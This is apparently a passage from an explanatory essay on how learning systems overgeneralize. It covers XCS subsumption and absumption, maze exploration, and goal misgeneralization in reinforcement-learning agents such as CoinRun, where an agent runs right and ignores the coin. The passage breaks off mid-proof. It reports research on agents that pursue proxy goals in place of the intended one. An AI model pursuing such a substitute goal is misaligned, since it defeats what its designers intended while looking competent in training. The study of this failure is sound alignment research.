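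Action set subsumption applies to rules already in the population. *Efficient Use of heuristics for accelerating XCS-based Policy Learning in Markov Games* (2020) describes how XCS finds the most general rule in the action set that is accurate and experienced, and uses it to absorb others. If #:go meets these conditions and has ten copies, and 0:go has six, the result is sixteen copies of #:go.

Descendants of XCS still use both forms. The version of UCS in *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) tests whether the general rule's fitness is above a threshold, instead of testing whether its error is below a threshold. When the general rule absorbs another rule, it is credited with all of that rule's copies.

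### How subsumption deletes a needed exception

The accuracy test uses only the rewards a rule has received so far. Suppose the go-or-stop machine, with its original one-digit input and rewards of 1000 and 0, has never encountered a blocked signal. Going has always earned 1000 and stopping has always earned 0. The rules #:go and #:stop therefore both have errors close to 0, and each has been used more than 20 times.

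The signal is clear again, and XCS tries stopping. It breeds from #:stop, and mutation changes the # in one copy to 1. This produces 1:stop, the rule the machine will need when something blocks the way. But #:stop is experienced, looks accurate, has the same action and matches everything that 1:stop matches, so XCS discards 1:stop without ever trying it.

A rule can absorb only rules with the same action, so "always stop" absorbs the exception here rather than "always go." "Always go" absorbs 0:go, the rule that should replace it once "always go" turns out to fail. It also absorbs any new copy of 1:go, which would learn that going earns nothing when the way is blocked. That leaves #:go and #:stop, the same kind of pair that took over the population in the imbalanced multiplexer.

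A simple calculation, not an experiment, gives a rough idea of how often a general rule can pass the tests this way. If the rule fails in a fraction q of its uses, its chance of not failing in n independent uses is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| How often the rule fails | No failure in 20 uses | No failure in 200 uses | No failure in 2000 uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 use in 10 | 12% | about 0% | about 0% |
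| 1 use in 100 | 82% | 13% | about 0% |
| 1 use in 1000 | 98% | 82% | 14% |

An experience threshold of 20 uses is reasonable for a rule that fails one time in ten but almost useless for one that fails one time in a thousand. If a rule's failure rate is q, the threshold has to be about 3/q to leave only a 5% chance that the rule reaches it without failing. That is 300 uses for a failure rate of one in a hundred and 3000 for one in a thousand.

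Raising the experience threshold only delays when an overgeneral rule can absorb narrower ones, unless the designer also lowers the learning rate. After a rule fails, XCS lowers its error estimate with each correct use. With a learning rate of 0.2 and an error tolerance of 10, the rule passes the accuracy test again after 21 correct uses, and its experience count never falls. Once its experience exceeds the threshold, a rule that fails once in a hundred uses can therefore absorb narrower rules about 81% of the time.

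Whether 1:go survives also depends on when XCS applies subsumption. Suppose that 1:go has survived so far, a blocked signal arrives and XCS tries going. The action set contains #:go and 1:go. Shoeleh and colleagues place action set subsumption at the point where XCS forms the set. If #:go still has an error of 0 then, it absorbs 1:go just before the reward of 0 arrives. *Efficient Use of heuristics for accelerating XCS-based Policy Learning in Markov Games* places subsumption after XCS has updated the rules. By then, the reward of 0 has raised the error of #:go from 0 to 160, so 1:go survives.

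However, updating first does not protect 0:go, because the two rules share action sets only when the way is clear, and #:go is always right then.

### What subsumption gains, and what turning it off costs

The main benefit of subsumption is a smaller set of distinct rules, which is easier to read and makes each step faster, because XCS compares every distinct rule with every input. The 16 maximally general rules that XCS needs for the 6-bit multiplexer have 416 narrower versions between them, and without subsumption any of these can take up space in the population until XCS happens to delete it.

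Turning subsumption off gives a new exception a chance to be tested, but not a very good one. Suppose a population holds 400 rules and XCS deletes two at random on every step. A rule with a single copy has a 61% chance of lasting 100 steps but only a 0.7% chance of lasting 1000. XCS usually breeds less often than this, which gives rare rules more time, but an exception that applies once in a thousand steps could still easily disappear before XCS uses it.

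A designer can also turn off only one of the two forms of subsumption. Action set subsumption seems riskier because it can remove every copy of an established rule at once, while GA subsumption removes only new rules, which mutation or crossover may produce again.

### Absumption: narrowing rules that turn out to be too general

Subsumption removes rules that are too narrow, but XCS has no equally direct way to repair a rule that is too general. Liu, Browne and Xue (2019) introduced absumption for this purpose in *Absumption to complement subsumption in learning classifier systems*. When the program finds that a rule is overgeneral, it makes the rule more specific instead of waiting for evolution to replace it.

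The 6-bit multiplexer rule ##000#:0 is wrong only on the input 110001. Changing any one of its three # symbols to 0 excludes that input, so the possible replacements are 0#000#:0, #0000#:0 and ##0000:0. All three are always right, and together they cover all seven inputs that the original rule got right. In the go-or-stop machine, the same repair changes #:go to 0:go after the first collision.

Liu, Browne and Xue tested absumption on complex Boolean problems, which have true-or-false inputs and answers. In these, the effect of one input can depend on others, different inputs can matter in different cases, and two plausible but competing rules can cover the same case. They consider overgeneral rules especially harmful when rules overlap like this. Absumption improved XCS's performance during training. By correcting overgeneral rules, it also let them compact the final rule sets enough to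 show the underlying patterns precisely.

The original method worked only with binary inputs. *Mechanisms to alleviate over-generalization in XCS for continuous-valued input spaces* (Wagner and Stein, 2022) adapted both it and Specify, another operator that narrows rules, to versions of XCS that take real numbers. Rules for real numbers have no # symbols to replace, so Wagner and Stein proposed new ways to identify and narrow overgeneral rules. They tested the results on standard classification benchmarks, agricultural data, a multi-step task and several regression tasks, in which the program predicts a number.

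The rule populations became significantly more accurate, especially on tasks where XCS tended to form overgeneral rules. They also became less general overall, as Wagner and Stein intended. It usually takes more rules to cover the same inputs when the rules are less general, so the more accurate populations may also be less compact.

Liu and his coauthors developed the method further in *Absumption and subsumption based learning classifier systems* (2020) and then adapted it for practical data in *Absumption and Subsumption based Learning Classifier System for Real-World Continuous-based Problems* (2023). Schönberner and colleagues describe a newer version, ASCS_R+, which evolves the sets of training examples that rules cover rather than the rules' conditions. It applies absumption and subsumption to those sets to reduce overfitting. On data sets with 2048 features, it was substantially more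 accurate than UCS and the real-number version of XCS and used smaller populations, though large deep learning models still did better.

These tests show that absumption helps with overgeneral rules whose mistakes appear in the training data, but it can't repair a rule that has not yet made a mistake. If one signal in a thousand is blocked, the rule "always go" has an 82% chance of getting through its first 200 uses without a collision, and absumption can't narrow it before the first collision.

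## Mazes: situations that are rare because the learner seldom goes there

In a maze, the agent's own moves determine which situations it meets and how often, whereas in the imbalanced multiplexer the experimenters chose how often a rare input came up. Between 1997 and 1999, Pier Luca Lanzi published a series of papers on XCS in mazes. XCS could solve small mazes almost perfectly, but in larger ones overgeneral rules kept it from finding the shortest paths. Lanzi traced the problem to parts of the maze that the agent did not visit often enough.

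### The maze tasks

As in the ZCS experiments, the agent senses the eight cells around it and tries to move into one of them. *Comparison of Adaptive Behaviors of an Animat in Different Markovian 2-D Environments* (Najarpour Foroushani, 2013) describes the usual coding, which uses two digits for each neighboring cell: 00 for empty, 10 for an obstacle and 11 for food. If the agent tries to enter an obstacle, it stays where it is and loses a step. Reaching the food earns a reward of 1000 and ends the trial, and the next trial starts in a random empty cell. Researchers also cap trials, at 500 steps in *Tournament selection in zeroth-level classifier systems based on average reward reinforcement learning* (2016) and at 1500 in Najarpour Foroushani's hardest maze.

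XCS alternates between exploration trials, in which it moves at random and breeds rules, and test trials. Its score is the average number of steps it takes to reach food over the last 50 test trials. In some experiments, the agent explores by moving at random about half the time and otherwise making the move that looks best. *Learning classifier systems with memory condition to solve non-Markov problems* (2012) traces this mixed form of exploration to Wilson, Lanzi and others.

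### Which mazes XCS solved

In a 1997 study, Lanzi found that XCS's tendency to generalize kept it from reaching the best possible performance in a maze called Maze4. Lanzi later found the same in Maze6 and in Woods14, the 18-cell corridor that Cliff and Ross had built to test ZCS. The 1999 study also included Maze5, which has 36 empty cells, 44 obstacles and one piece of food.

Najarpour Foroushani ran XCS for 10,000 trials in Maze5 and two easier mazes, with and without subsumption. The average number of steps to food differed sharply between the mazes.

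| Maze | Shortest paths | XCS without subsumption | XCS with subsumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woods1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Woods2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Maze5 | 5 | 11 | 150 to 700 |

XCS had 2500 rules in Maze5 and 800 in the other two mazes, so a smaller rule population does not explain the failure. Najarpour Foroushani attributes the failure to overgeneral rules, a problem that subsumption made worse by letting those rules absorb narrower ones.

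Very different behavior can produce the same average. An agent could average 11 steps by taking six extra steps from every cell, or by walking the shortest path in nearly every trial and getting stuck until the 1500-step cap in one trial out of 250. By the same arithmetic, an agent that got stuck in 10% of trials would average about 150 steps, and one that got stuck in 46% would average about 700.

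### Why some cells go uncorrected

XCS can detect that a rule is wrong in a cell only by using the rule there. Lanzi (1998), in *Generalization in Wilson's classifier system*, proposed that XCS fails when the maze's layout and the way the agent explores it keep the agent from visiting every area often.

The time it takes to reach food by moving at random is a rough guide to how serious this is. An agent that reaches food quickly soon starts again in a new random cell, so it visits all parts of the maze in quick succession, while an agent that takes a long time is more likely to spend much of it in one area. A random walk to food takes about 27 steps in Woods2. It takes about 940 on average in Woods14, where one of the eight possible moves leads forward, one leads back and the rest run into trees.

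A long stay in one area matters because a rule's recorded error fades, as it did in the imbalanced multiplexer. Suppose a rule predicts payoffs accurately in one part of the maze and is off by 1000 in another. With the learning rate of 0.2 and the error tolerance of 5 that Najarpour Foroushani used in Maze5, the rule counts as accurate again after about 25 good predictions. An agent moving at random tries a given direction once every eight steps on average, so this takes about 200 steps in the part where the rule works. The rule can then reproduce freely, and it has the usual advantage of being general. *An Approach to Analyze Niche Evolution in XCS Models* (2025) notes that more general rules appear in more niches. Meanwhile, XCS may delete correct rules for cells that the agent has not entered for hundreds of steps.

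Once the agent starts following its rules during training, the rules also change which cells it visits. This effect is easy to calculate for the 18-cell corridor if we assume the agent has already learned the right moves and starts each trial in a random cell.

| How the agent moves during training | Steps per trial in the cell next to the food | Steps per trial in the farthest cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
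| Always at random | 8 | 76 |
| Half at random, half by its rules | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| Always by its rules | 1 | 0.06 |

An agent that moves at random spends almost ten times as long in the cell farthest from the food as in the nearest one. If it follows good rules for half of its moves, it spends about 14 times as long in the nearest cell as in the farthest. Distant cells therefore become rare as the agent improves. The rules that reproduce most are then those that work near the food, and if they are too general, they also apply in distant cells, where they give the wrong moves.

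A wrong move in a distant cell does not always make visits to that cell rarer. If the agent keeps returning to the cell, XCS gets many chances to correct the rule. But the agent can get stuck going back and forth between two cells, and then it sees nothing of the rest of the maze until the trial ends. Najarpour Foroushani describes how XCS can create new rules to break such loops.

### Narrowing the rules or moving the agent

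Lanzi tried two remedies. The first, an operator called Specify, looks for action sets with unusually large prediction errors. It picks a rule from such a set, favoring rules with large errors, and copies it, replacing some of the # symbols with the digits of the current input. The copy still applies in the agent's present cell but in fewer other cells. Specify therefore favors narrower rules, to offset XCS's pressure toward general ones.

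Lanzi found that XCS with Specify handled a wider variety of mazes and was less sensitive to population size. Najarpour Foroushani combined Specify with a different way of updating predictions, described below. This version quickly came close to the shortest paths in Maze5, but it made little difference in Woods1 and Woods2, where XCS already did well.

Like absumption, Specify can't narrow a rule until the rule has made an error. Specify also takes the digits for the narrower copy from the current input, so it can create a rule for a distant cell only when the agent is in that cell.

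Lanzi's second remedy, teletransportation, changes how often the agent visits each part of the maze. If the agent has not found food after a set number of exploration steps, the experimenter moves it to another random empty cell. When that number is low, the agent cannot stay in one area for long and visits all parts of the maze about equally often. Lanzi introduced the method as a theoretical tool for testing the hypothesis about exploration. In the 1999 study, XCS performed far better when forced to explore more of the maze, even though it generalized in the same way as before. This is good evidence that the pattern of visits was a large part of the problem.

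Teletransportation is easy in a simulation, but a robot in a building can't jump to a random room. The experimenter also has to know which situations exist in order to place the agent in them.

### Gradient-based updates

Later work changed how rules learn from each payoff. In standard XCS, every rule in the action set moves its prediction p toward the payoff P by the same fraction β of the remaining gap. Butz, Goldberg and Lanzi, in *Gradient-Based Learning Updates Improve XCS Performance in Multistep Problems*, borrowed an idea from the training of neural networks and scaled the change by the rule's share of the set's fitness:

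p ← p + β(P − p) × F / (the sum of F over the action set)

Suppose an overgeneral rule predicts 710, a payoff it learned near the food, and the agent reaches a distant cell where the rule's move is worth about 65. In the standard version with β at 0.2, ten uses there shrink the gap from 645 to about 69, so the rule soon looks fairly accurate there. If a better rule for the same move holds 95% of the fitness, the new formula leaves a gap of about 583 after ten uses, so the overgeneral rule continues to make large errors and its fitness stays low. But if the overgeneral rule is the only one in the action set, its share is 100% and the two formulas are identical. The new formula therefore helps a correct rule win only if one already exists.

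According to *Gradient descent methods in learning classifier systems* (2005), XCS had previously succeeded only on very small multi-step problems, and the new version reliably solved large and difficult mazes. In *Is Gradient Descent Method Effective for XCS?* (2004), Wada, Takadama and colleagues compared eight update formulas in Maze6, averaging 20 runs of each. Only the formula by Butz and his coauthors did better than standard XCS, and it reached the optimum. The formula that followed gradient descent strictly was among the two worst, so the improvement seems to come from how Butz's update works with the rest of XCS.

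The agent still needs to explore well under the new update. Drugowitsch and Barry (2005), in *XCS with Eligibility Traces*, report that it finds optimal predictions in Woods14 when trials start in random cells and the error tolerance is low. The low tolerance matters because discounting makes payoffs in distant cells very small. With a discount factor of 0.71, every move in the five most distant cells of the corridor is worth between about 2 and 12. At a tolerance of 10, a rule that recommends the same move in all five cells counts as accurate, however often the agent visits them.

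Drugowitsch and Barry also tried to speed up learning with eligibility traces, which use each new payoff to update rules from many earlier steps. They tested this on a task whose shortest path was seven steps. Because general rules apply to several states, the traces carried incorrect predictions back along the path, and performance sometimes got worse.

### Replaying past experience

Experience replay is another way to learn more from each step. The program stores what happened on past steps and repeatedly draws from this memory to update its predictions. Replay helped make deep Q-networks (DQN), neural networks that learn the value of each action, stable enough to train. *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (Stein, Maier and colleagues, 2020) added it to XCS. The memory held the latest 50,000 steps, and on each new step XCS learned from four of them, drawn at random. The genetic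 algorithm could also run on each replayed step.

This worked well in single-step tasks. On a version of the 6-bit multiplexer with real-number inputs, the average reward rose from 926 to 958 out of 1000, the average prediction error fell from 147 to 67, and XCS needed about 280 distinct rules instead of 410. In a task where XCS had to predict the color of each point in a picture of the video game character Mario, the reward rose from 880 to 945 with four replayed steps and to 960 with eight. On a breast cancer data set, the reward fell from 996 to 989, though predictions became more accurate.

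Stein and colleagues expected replay to help in tasks with many steps too, and they note that earlier work had suggested using stored experiences to fix the problem Lanzi found. But replay made overgeneralization worse. A random sample from the memory has the same imbalance as the memory, so a situation that makes up one step in a thousand also makes up about one replayed step in a thousand. Replay gives a correct rule for that situation more practice, but also gives an overgeneral rule more practice everywhere else. The overgeneral rule's error estimate settles sooner on a misleadingly low value, and the genetic algorithm, which now runs more often, spreads the rule faster. If the agent stops entering a situation altogether, the last record of it leaves the memory after 50,000 steps.

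XCS performed poorly even without replay. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, XCS found no solution in 29 of 30 runs, while a DQN failed in only three. Stein and colleagues then used teletransportation to spread the starting states more evenly. With this change, XCS had no failures in MountainCar or in a task that requires a long chain of correct actions.

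This remedy has a drawback in the third task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. When the cart and pole could start at any position, angle and speed, the task became much harder and would have needed far more training. The DQN did at least as well as XCS in all three tasks, although it also learned from unevenly distributed experience. Stein and colleagues say they do not fully understand why.

### When success hides the exceptions

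Random starts set a minimum on how often the agent visits each cell. In Maze5, each of the 36 empty cells is the starting point once in 36 trials on average, even if the agent never enters it otherwise. Without random starts, the agent may never visit some cells. Suppose an agent in Woods14 always starts six cells from the food and has stopped exploring. The overgeneral "move south" rule that Cliff and Ross described would fail in the seventh cell, but the agent never gets there because it always takes the shortest path. Every trial adds to the rule's record of accurate predictions. A worse agent would sometimes stray into the seventh cell and find that the rule's prediction was wrong there.

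Vargas, Takano and Murata (2013), in *Self Organizing Classifiers and Niched Fitness*, saw a milder form of this in a system designed to protect rare niches. Their program divides the maze into regions based on where the agent has been and gives each region its own small population of rules, so that rules for busy regions can't crowd out the others. In a maze with one wall, they reduced the maximum number of rules per region from 15 to 7. The busy regions then evolved faster, so the agent visited places near the wall even less often, and its moves in some places became inconsistent. They point out that the program may end up with no region for such places. Yet on average the agent reached the goal in about as few steps as before, and it learned to do so sooner.

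## CoinRun: an agent that learned to run right instead of reaching the coin

A learner in a maze can miss an exception because it seldom visits the cell where the exception applies. In the best-known experiment on goal misgeneralization, the exception never came up in training. The experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well neural networks play levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right. The level ends if the character touches an obstacle or enemy, or after 1000 steps.

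In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, getting the coin only when it happened to run into it. The team first called this an "objective robustness failure." In a later version of the paper, with Langosco as first author, they adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind.

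### How often the agent missed the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that picked at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. The coin often lies on the way, so an agent can collect it without looking for it. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding enemies and not getting stuck. In one level, with the coin in plain view behind it, the agent kept jumping against the right wall.

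In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues ran a more direct check by making the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward as before, so seeing the coin made almost no difference to how often the agent reached it. They had trained the agent with a different learning algorithm from the one Koch and colleagues used, so the failure does not depend on that algorithm.

Koch and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training further agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. At 2%, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level only about a third as often as before, and the rate fell further as random placement became more common. However, the agents died or got stuck more often. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the last fifth of the level, and their agent learned to reach coins anywhere.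 Later, in other environments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of levels that separate the two goals.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Koch and colleagues found similar failures in three more games. In the first, an agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner.

In the second experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow gem that appeared in random places, so position could not explain the result. When it then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went to the star. This was the wrong choice if the designer wanted an agent that collects gems, but training had not rewarded shape over color.

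The third game had keys and chests. Each chest took one key to open, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

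### What the network's value estimates track

The CoinRun network has two outputs, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from the current position. The critic helps train the actor but does not choose moves, so Koch and colleagues could check whether it had learned the value of the coin even though the actor ignored it.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no significant difference at any stage, but the estimates were much higher near the end of the level. The critic, too, had learned to associate reward with the end of the level, where the coin used to be.

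The team then replaced the end wall with one that the character could pass through. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. The critic had learned to treat being at the wall as a substitute for the coin, while the part of the same network that chose actions had learned to move right.

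### Losing competence and keeping it for another goal

An agent can fail in a new situation because it no longer acts competently. Langosco and colleagues show this in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives. They call this a capability failure, as distinct from goal misgeneralization.

Armstrong and colleagues write goal misgeneralization as a pair of conditions. Let R be the intended reward and R′ a different one. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning the way it chooses actions, and let π^R and π^R′ be policies that earn the most R and R′. The failure occurs if some R′ exists such that

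- in training, π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R
- in the test, π ≈ π^R′, but π^R′ and π^R differ

These conditions are too easy to meet if R′ can be anything, because someone could invent a reward for any behavior, even random twitching. Koch and colleagues therefore count something as a goal only if it helps predict what the agent will do.

The later version of their paper makes this precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, τ. p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is heading for some goal, averaged over many possible goals. p_dev(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is a "device" that looks up a move for each thing it observes, averaged over many possible lookup tables. Both allow for some random moves. If the agent earns little reward in the test but p_agt(τ) is higher than p_dev(τ), it has misgeneralized its goal.

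The team tried this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Lower numbers in the table's middle columns mean a better fit.

| Scripted behavior | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is goal-directed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
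| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method separates the second row, a wrong goal, from the third, a loss of competence. But the team wrote these paths themselves and did not apply the method to the CoinRun network. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. The result also depends on which lookup tables the method includes. "Always move right" is a very simple table, and it could easily fit a straight run along an open row better than a goal at the far end would.

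Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. They add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally define a system as capable of a task if a little extra training or a suitable prompt would make it do the task well.

### A correct reward that the agent could see

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since only the coin earned anything. But an agent that runs past a coin gets nothing, so it receives no clear sign of its mistake. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did receive a clear sign. It had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and its input included its past reward. During training it often had a partner, a program that visited the spheres in the right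 order, and it learned to follow that partner.

In the test, the researchers replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following it and collected more and more penalties, although it could have noticed them and started to explore. It still moved skillfully around obstacles, but it did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and it did much less harm.

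Researchers designed the CoinRun test to bring out the failure, though they had not built the agent to fail. Shah and colleagues say that they also designed many of their own examples to bring out failures, and that these examples therefore provide little evidence of how common the problem is.

### Does the agent have a goal or only a rule?

An agent in CoinRun could be pursuing a goal, "reach the end of the level", or following a rule, "move right", which requires no idea of where it is going. Both produce nearly the same moves in CoinRun, but the difference matters for predicting what a more capable agent would do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a mistaken idea of what is rewarding. A better model of the world makes such an agent pursue the wrong thing more competently, but it would not help an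 agent that only moves right.

Psychologists face the same question with animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a standard test in which an experimenter moves the water in a maze after a rat has learned where to find it. If the rat stops going to the old place after minimal training, the experimenter takes this as evidence of a goal. If the rat keeps going there, it may be acting from habit.

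Moving the coin shows that the CoinRun agent isn't running toward the coin. To test whether it is running toward the end of the level, an experimenter has to change the end of the level. The experiment with a wall the agent could pass through did this, and its result counts against "reach the wall." The result fits "move right," but it also fits "get as far right as possible," which could be a goal. A level where the only way to the right starts with a long detour to the left would distinguish the two.

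One study suggests that the agent hardly notices the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when it was unsure of its next move. The agent mostly asked for help at the right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it came across a coin in the wrong place.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two more programs, directly on the test levels, to decide when to call the expert. One received the game's images and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features and called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It seemed to respond instead to ledges, where coins often were. The researchers conclude that these features do not represent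 the coin. But they took the features from near the end of the network, so an earlier layer might still have detected the coin.

The evidence from the cheese maze suggests the opposite. Walls force detours, so an agent that finds the corner of a new maze must do more than repeat one move. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco's maze agents, which was trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the upper right. In tests on about 5000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, the agent reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point of choice, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time.

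They also found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the network tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent toward a location the researchers had picked. A fixed rule can't easily explain this. The agent seems to have had at least two goals, and which one it pursued depended on the layout. But the cheese's position had varied a little during training, which gave the agent some reason to track it. The CoinRun agent had no such reason to track the coin.

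*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither kind of test can settle the matter alone, because tests of behavior depend on what the researcher already counts as a goal, and tests of internal activity depend on how the researcher interprets that activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two for a language model that moves around a grid. It compares the model's moves with the map and plan that researchers can decode from its internal activity, since a model may miss a goal only because it misjudges where things are.

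*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a policy that is easier to read, a decision tree, which chooses each action through a series of simple tests. The tree learns to cross a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never move. It solves that grid, but anyone who reads the tree can see that it has not learned the general task of finding the goal.

### Color, shape and chance

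Later experiments changed how researchers interpret the agent's choice of color over shape. In the later version of that test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the images for the network made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They fixed this and trained more than 1000 agents in a simpler maze.

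Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many preferred the line when it was green. A computer makes yellow by combining red and green, so a network can learn to detect a yellow line by its red part or its green part. Which one it learns is arbitrary, and agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training made different choices. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so an experiment with a few agents would probably have missed it.

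Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more consistent preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach one colored shape, or first one and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they fitted one score per object, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Training had not rewarded consistent choices between objects. In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of the original result. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. This consistency makes it more useful to describe the agents as having goals, even if those goals are partly accidental.

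### Nothing in training contradicted the rule

In the original CoinRun training, every level had its coin at the right end, so running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward. The network was never trained on a level where the two differed, so no better way of scoring its experience could have revealed the mistake. In the imbalanced multiplexer at a ratio of 128, by contrast, the classifier system XCS received thousands of inputs on which its overgeneral rule was wrong, but failed to make good use of them.

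*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, but pursuing the second leads to very bad results by the standard of the first in some other situation. If training guarantees only that the agent is capable and does as well as possible in the training situations, it may produce an agent that pursues the second goal, though the proof does not show that it will. Moving right is a very simple policy, and Koch and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one, easier to predict, or rewarded more often along the way.

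Outside feedback helps only if the intended goal and the simpler rule sometimes lead to different actions during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) had the language model GPT-4 compare an agent's paths through mazes where the cheese's location varied. They turned GPT-4's preferences into a new reward and continued training the agent with it in the original mazes. This improved the agent's test results for most sizes of the region where the cheese could appear during training. It made no difference when the cheese was always in the corner, although GPT-4 usually recognized that the agent might be learning the location instead of the cheese.

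Armstrong and colleagues did better by letting their agent explore 50 of the new CoinRun levels without reward. Their program used images from these levels to produce two guesses about what had earned the reward in training, roughly "reach the coin" and "reach the right end," and a person had to choose the intended one. After further training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, up from 59.13%.

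## Cheese in the corner: varying how often training separates two goals

Koch and colleagues improved their CoinRun agent a good deal by moving the coin in 2% of training levels, but they did not try smaller shares. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built mazes in which they could set the share of training levels that separate the two goals anywhere from zero to 100%, much as Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla set the imbalance ratio in the multiplexer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved when ordinary training can allow an agent with the wrong goal, and they tested a training method that searches for levels where the agent does badly.

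### The maze

A mouse moves one step at a time through a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Most cells have a 25% chance of holding a wall. The episode ends when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese, which earns a reward of 1, or after 128 steps with no reward. The neural network that controls the mouse receives the whole maze as input, including the cheese.

The intended goal is to reach the cheese. The proxy goal is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese usually is during training. The mouse never gets a reward for reaching the corner itself.

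If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other, so the level gives the mouse no reason to prefer either goal. More generally, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than some amount C. (A policy's return is the total reward it earns, discounted for delay.)

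The words "at least one" mean that a proxy-pursuing mouse can do badly on a distinguishing level, but does not have to. Suppose the cheese is in the middle of the maze. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there does perfectly by the proxy but gets no cheese. A mouse that touches the corner and then fetches the cheese also does perfectly by the proxy, and it loses only a little time.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from 0.00001 (one level in 100,000) to 0.1, and also tried 0 and 1. They then tested every mouse on levels with the cheese in a random place. The shares are slightly approximate because walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of the corner levels and 7% of the others, and the mouse learns nothing about either goal from a level where it can't reach the cheese.

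### Why a mouse that ignores the cheese can count as nearly optimal

Training never finds exactly the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it may stop at any policy whose average return is within a tolerance, ε, of the best. This tolerance limits how much reward the whole policy can lose, whereas the error tolerance in XCS applies to one rule's predictions.

Their Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximize average return over a fixed mix of levels. It says that if α is no larger than ε, some policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly and still counts as nearly optimal. The proof assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1, and it takes four steps:

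1. Take a policy that is best for the proxy goal in every level. In distinguishing levels, where there may be several, choose one that does badly on the intended goal.
2. In non-distinguishing levels, which make up 1 − α of training, this policy is also best for the intended goal, so it loses nothing.
3. In distinguishing levels, which make up the remaining α, it earns at least 0 and the best policy earns at most 1. It therefore loses at most 1.
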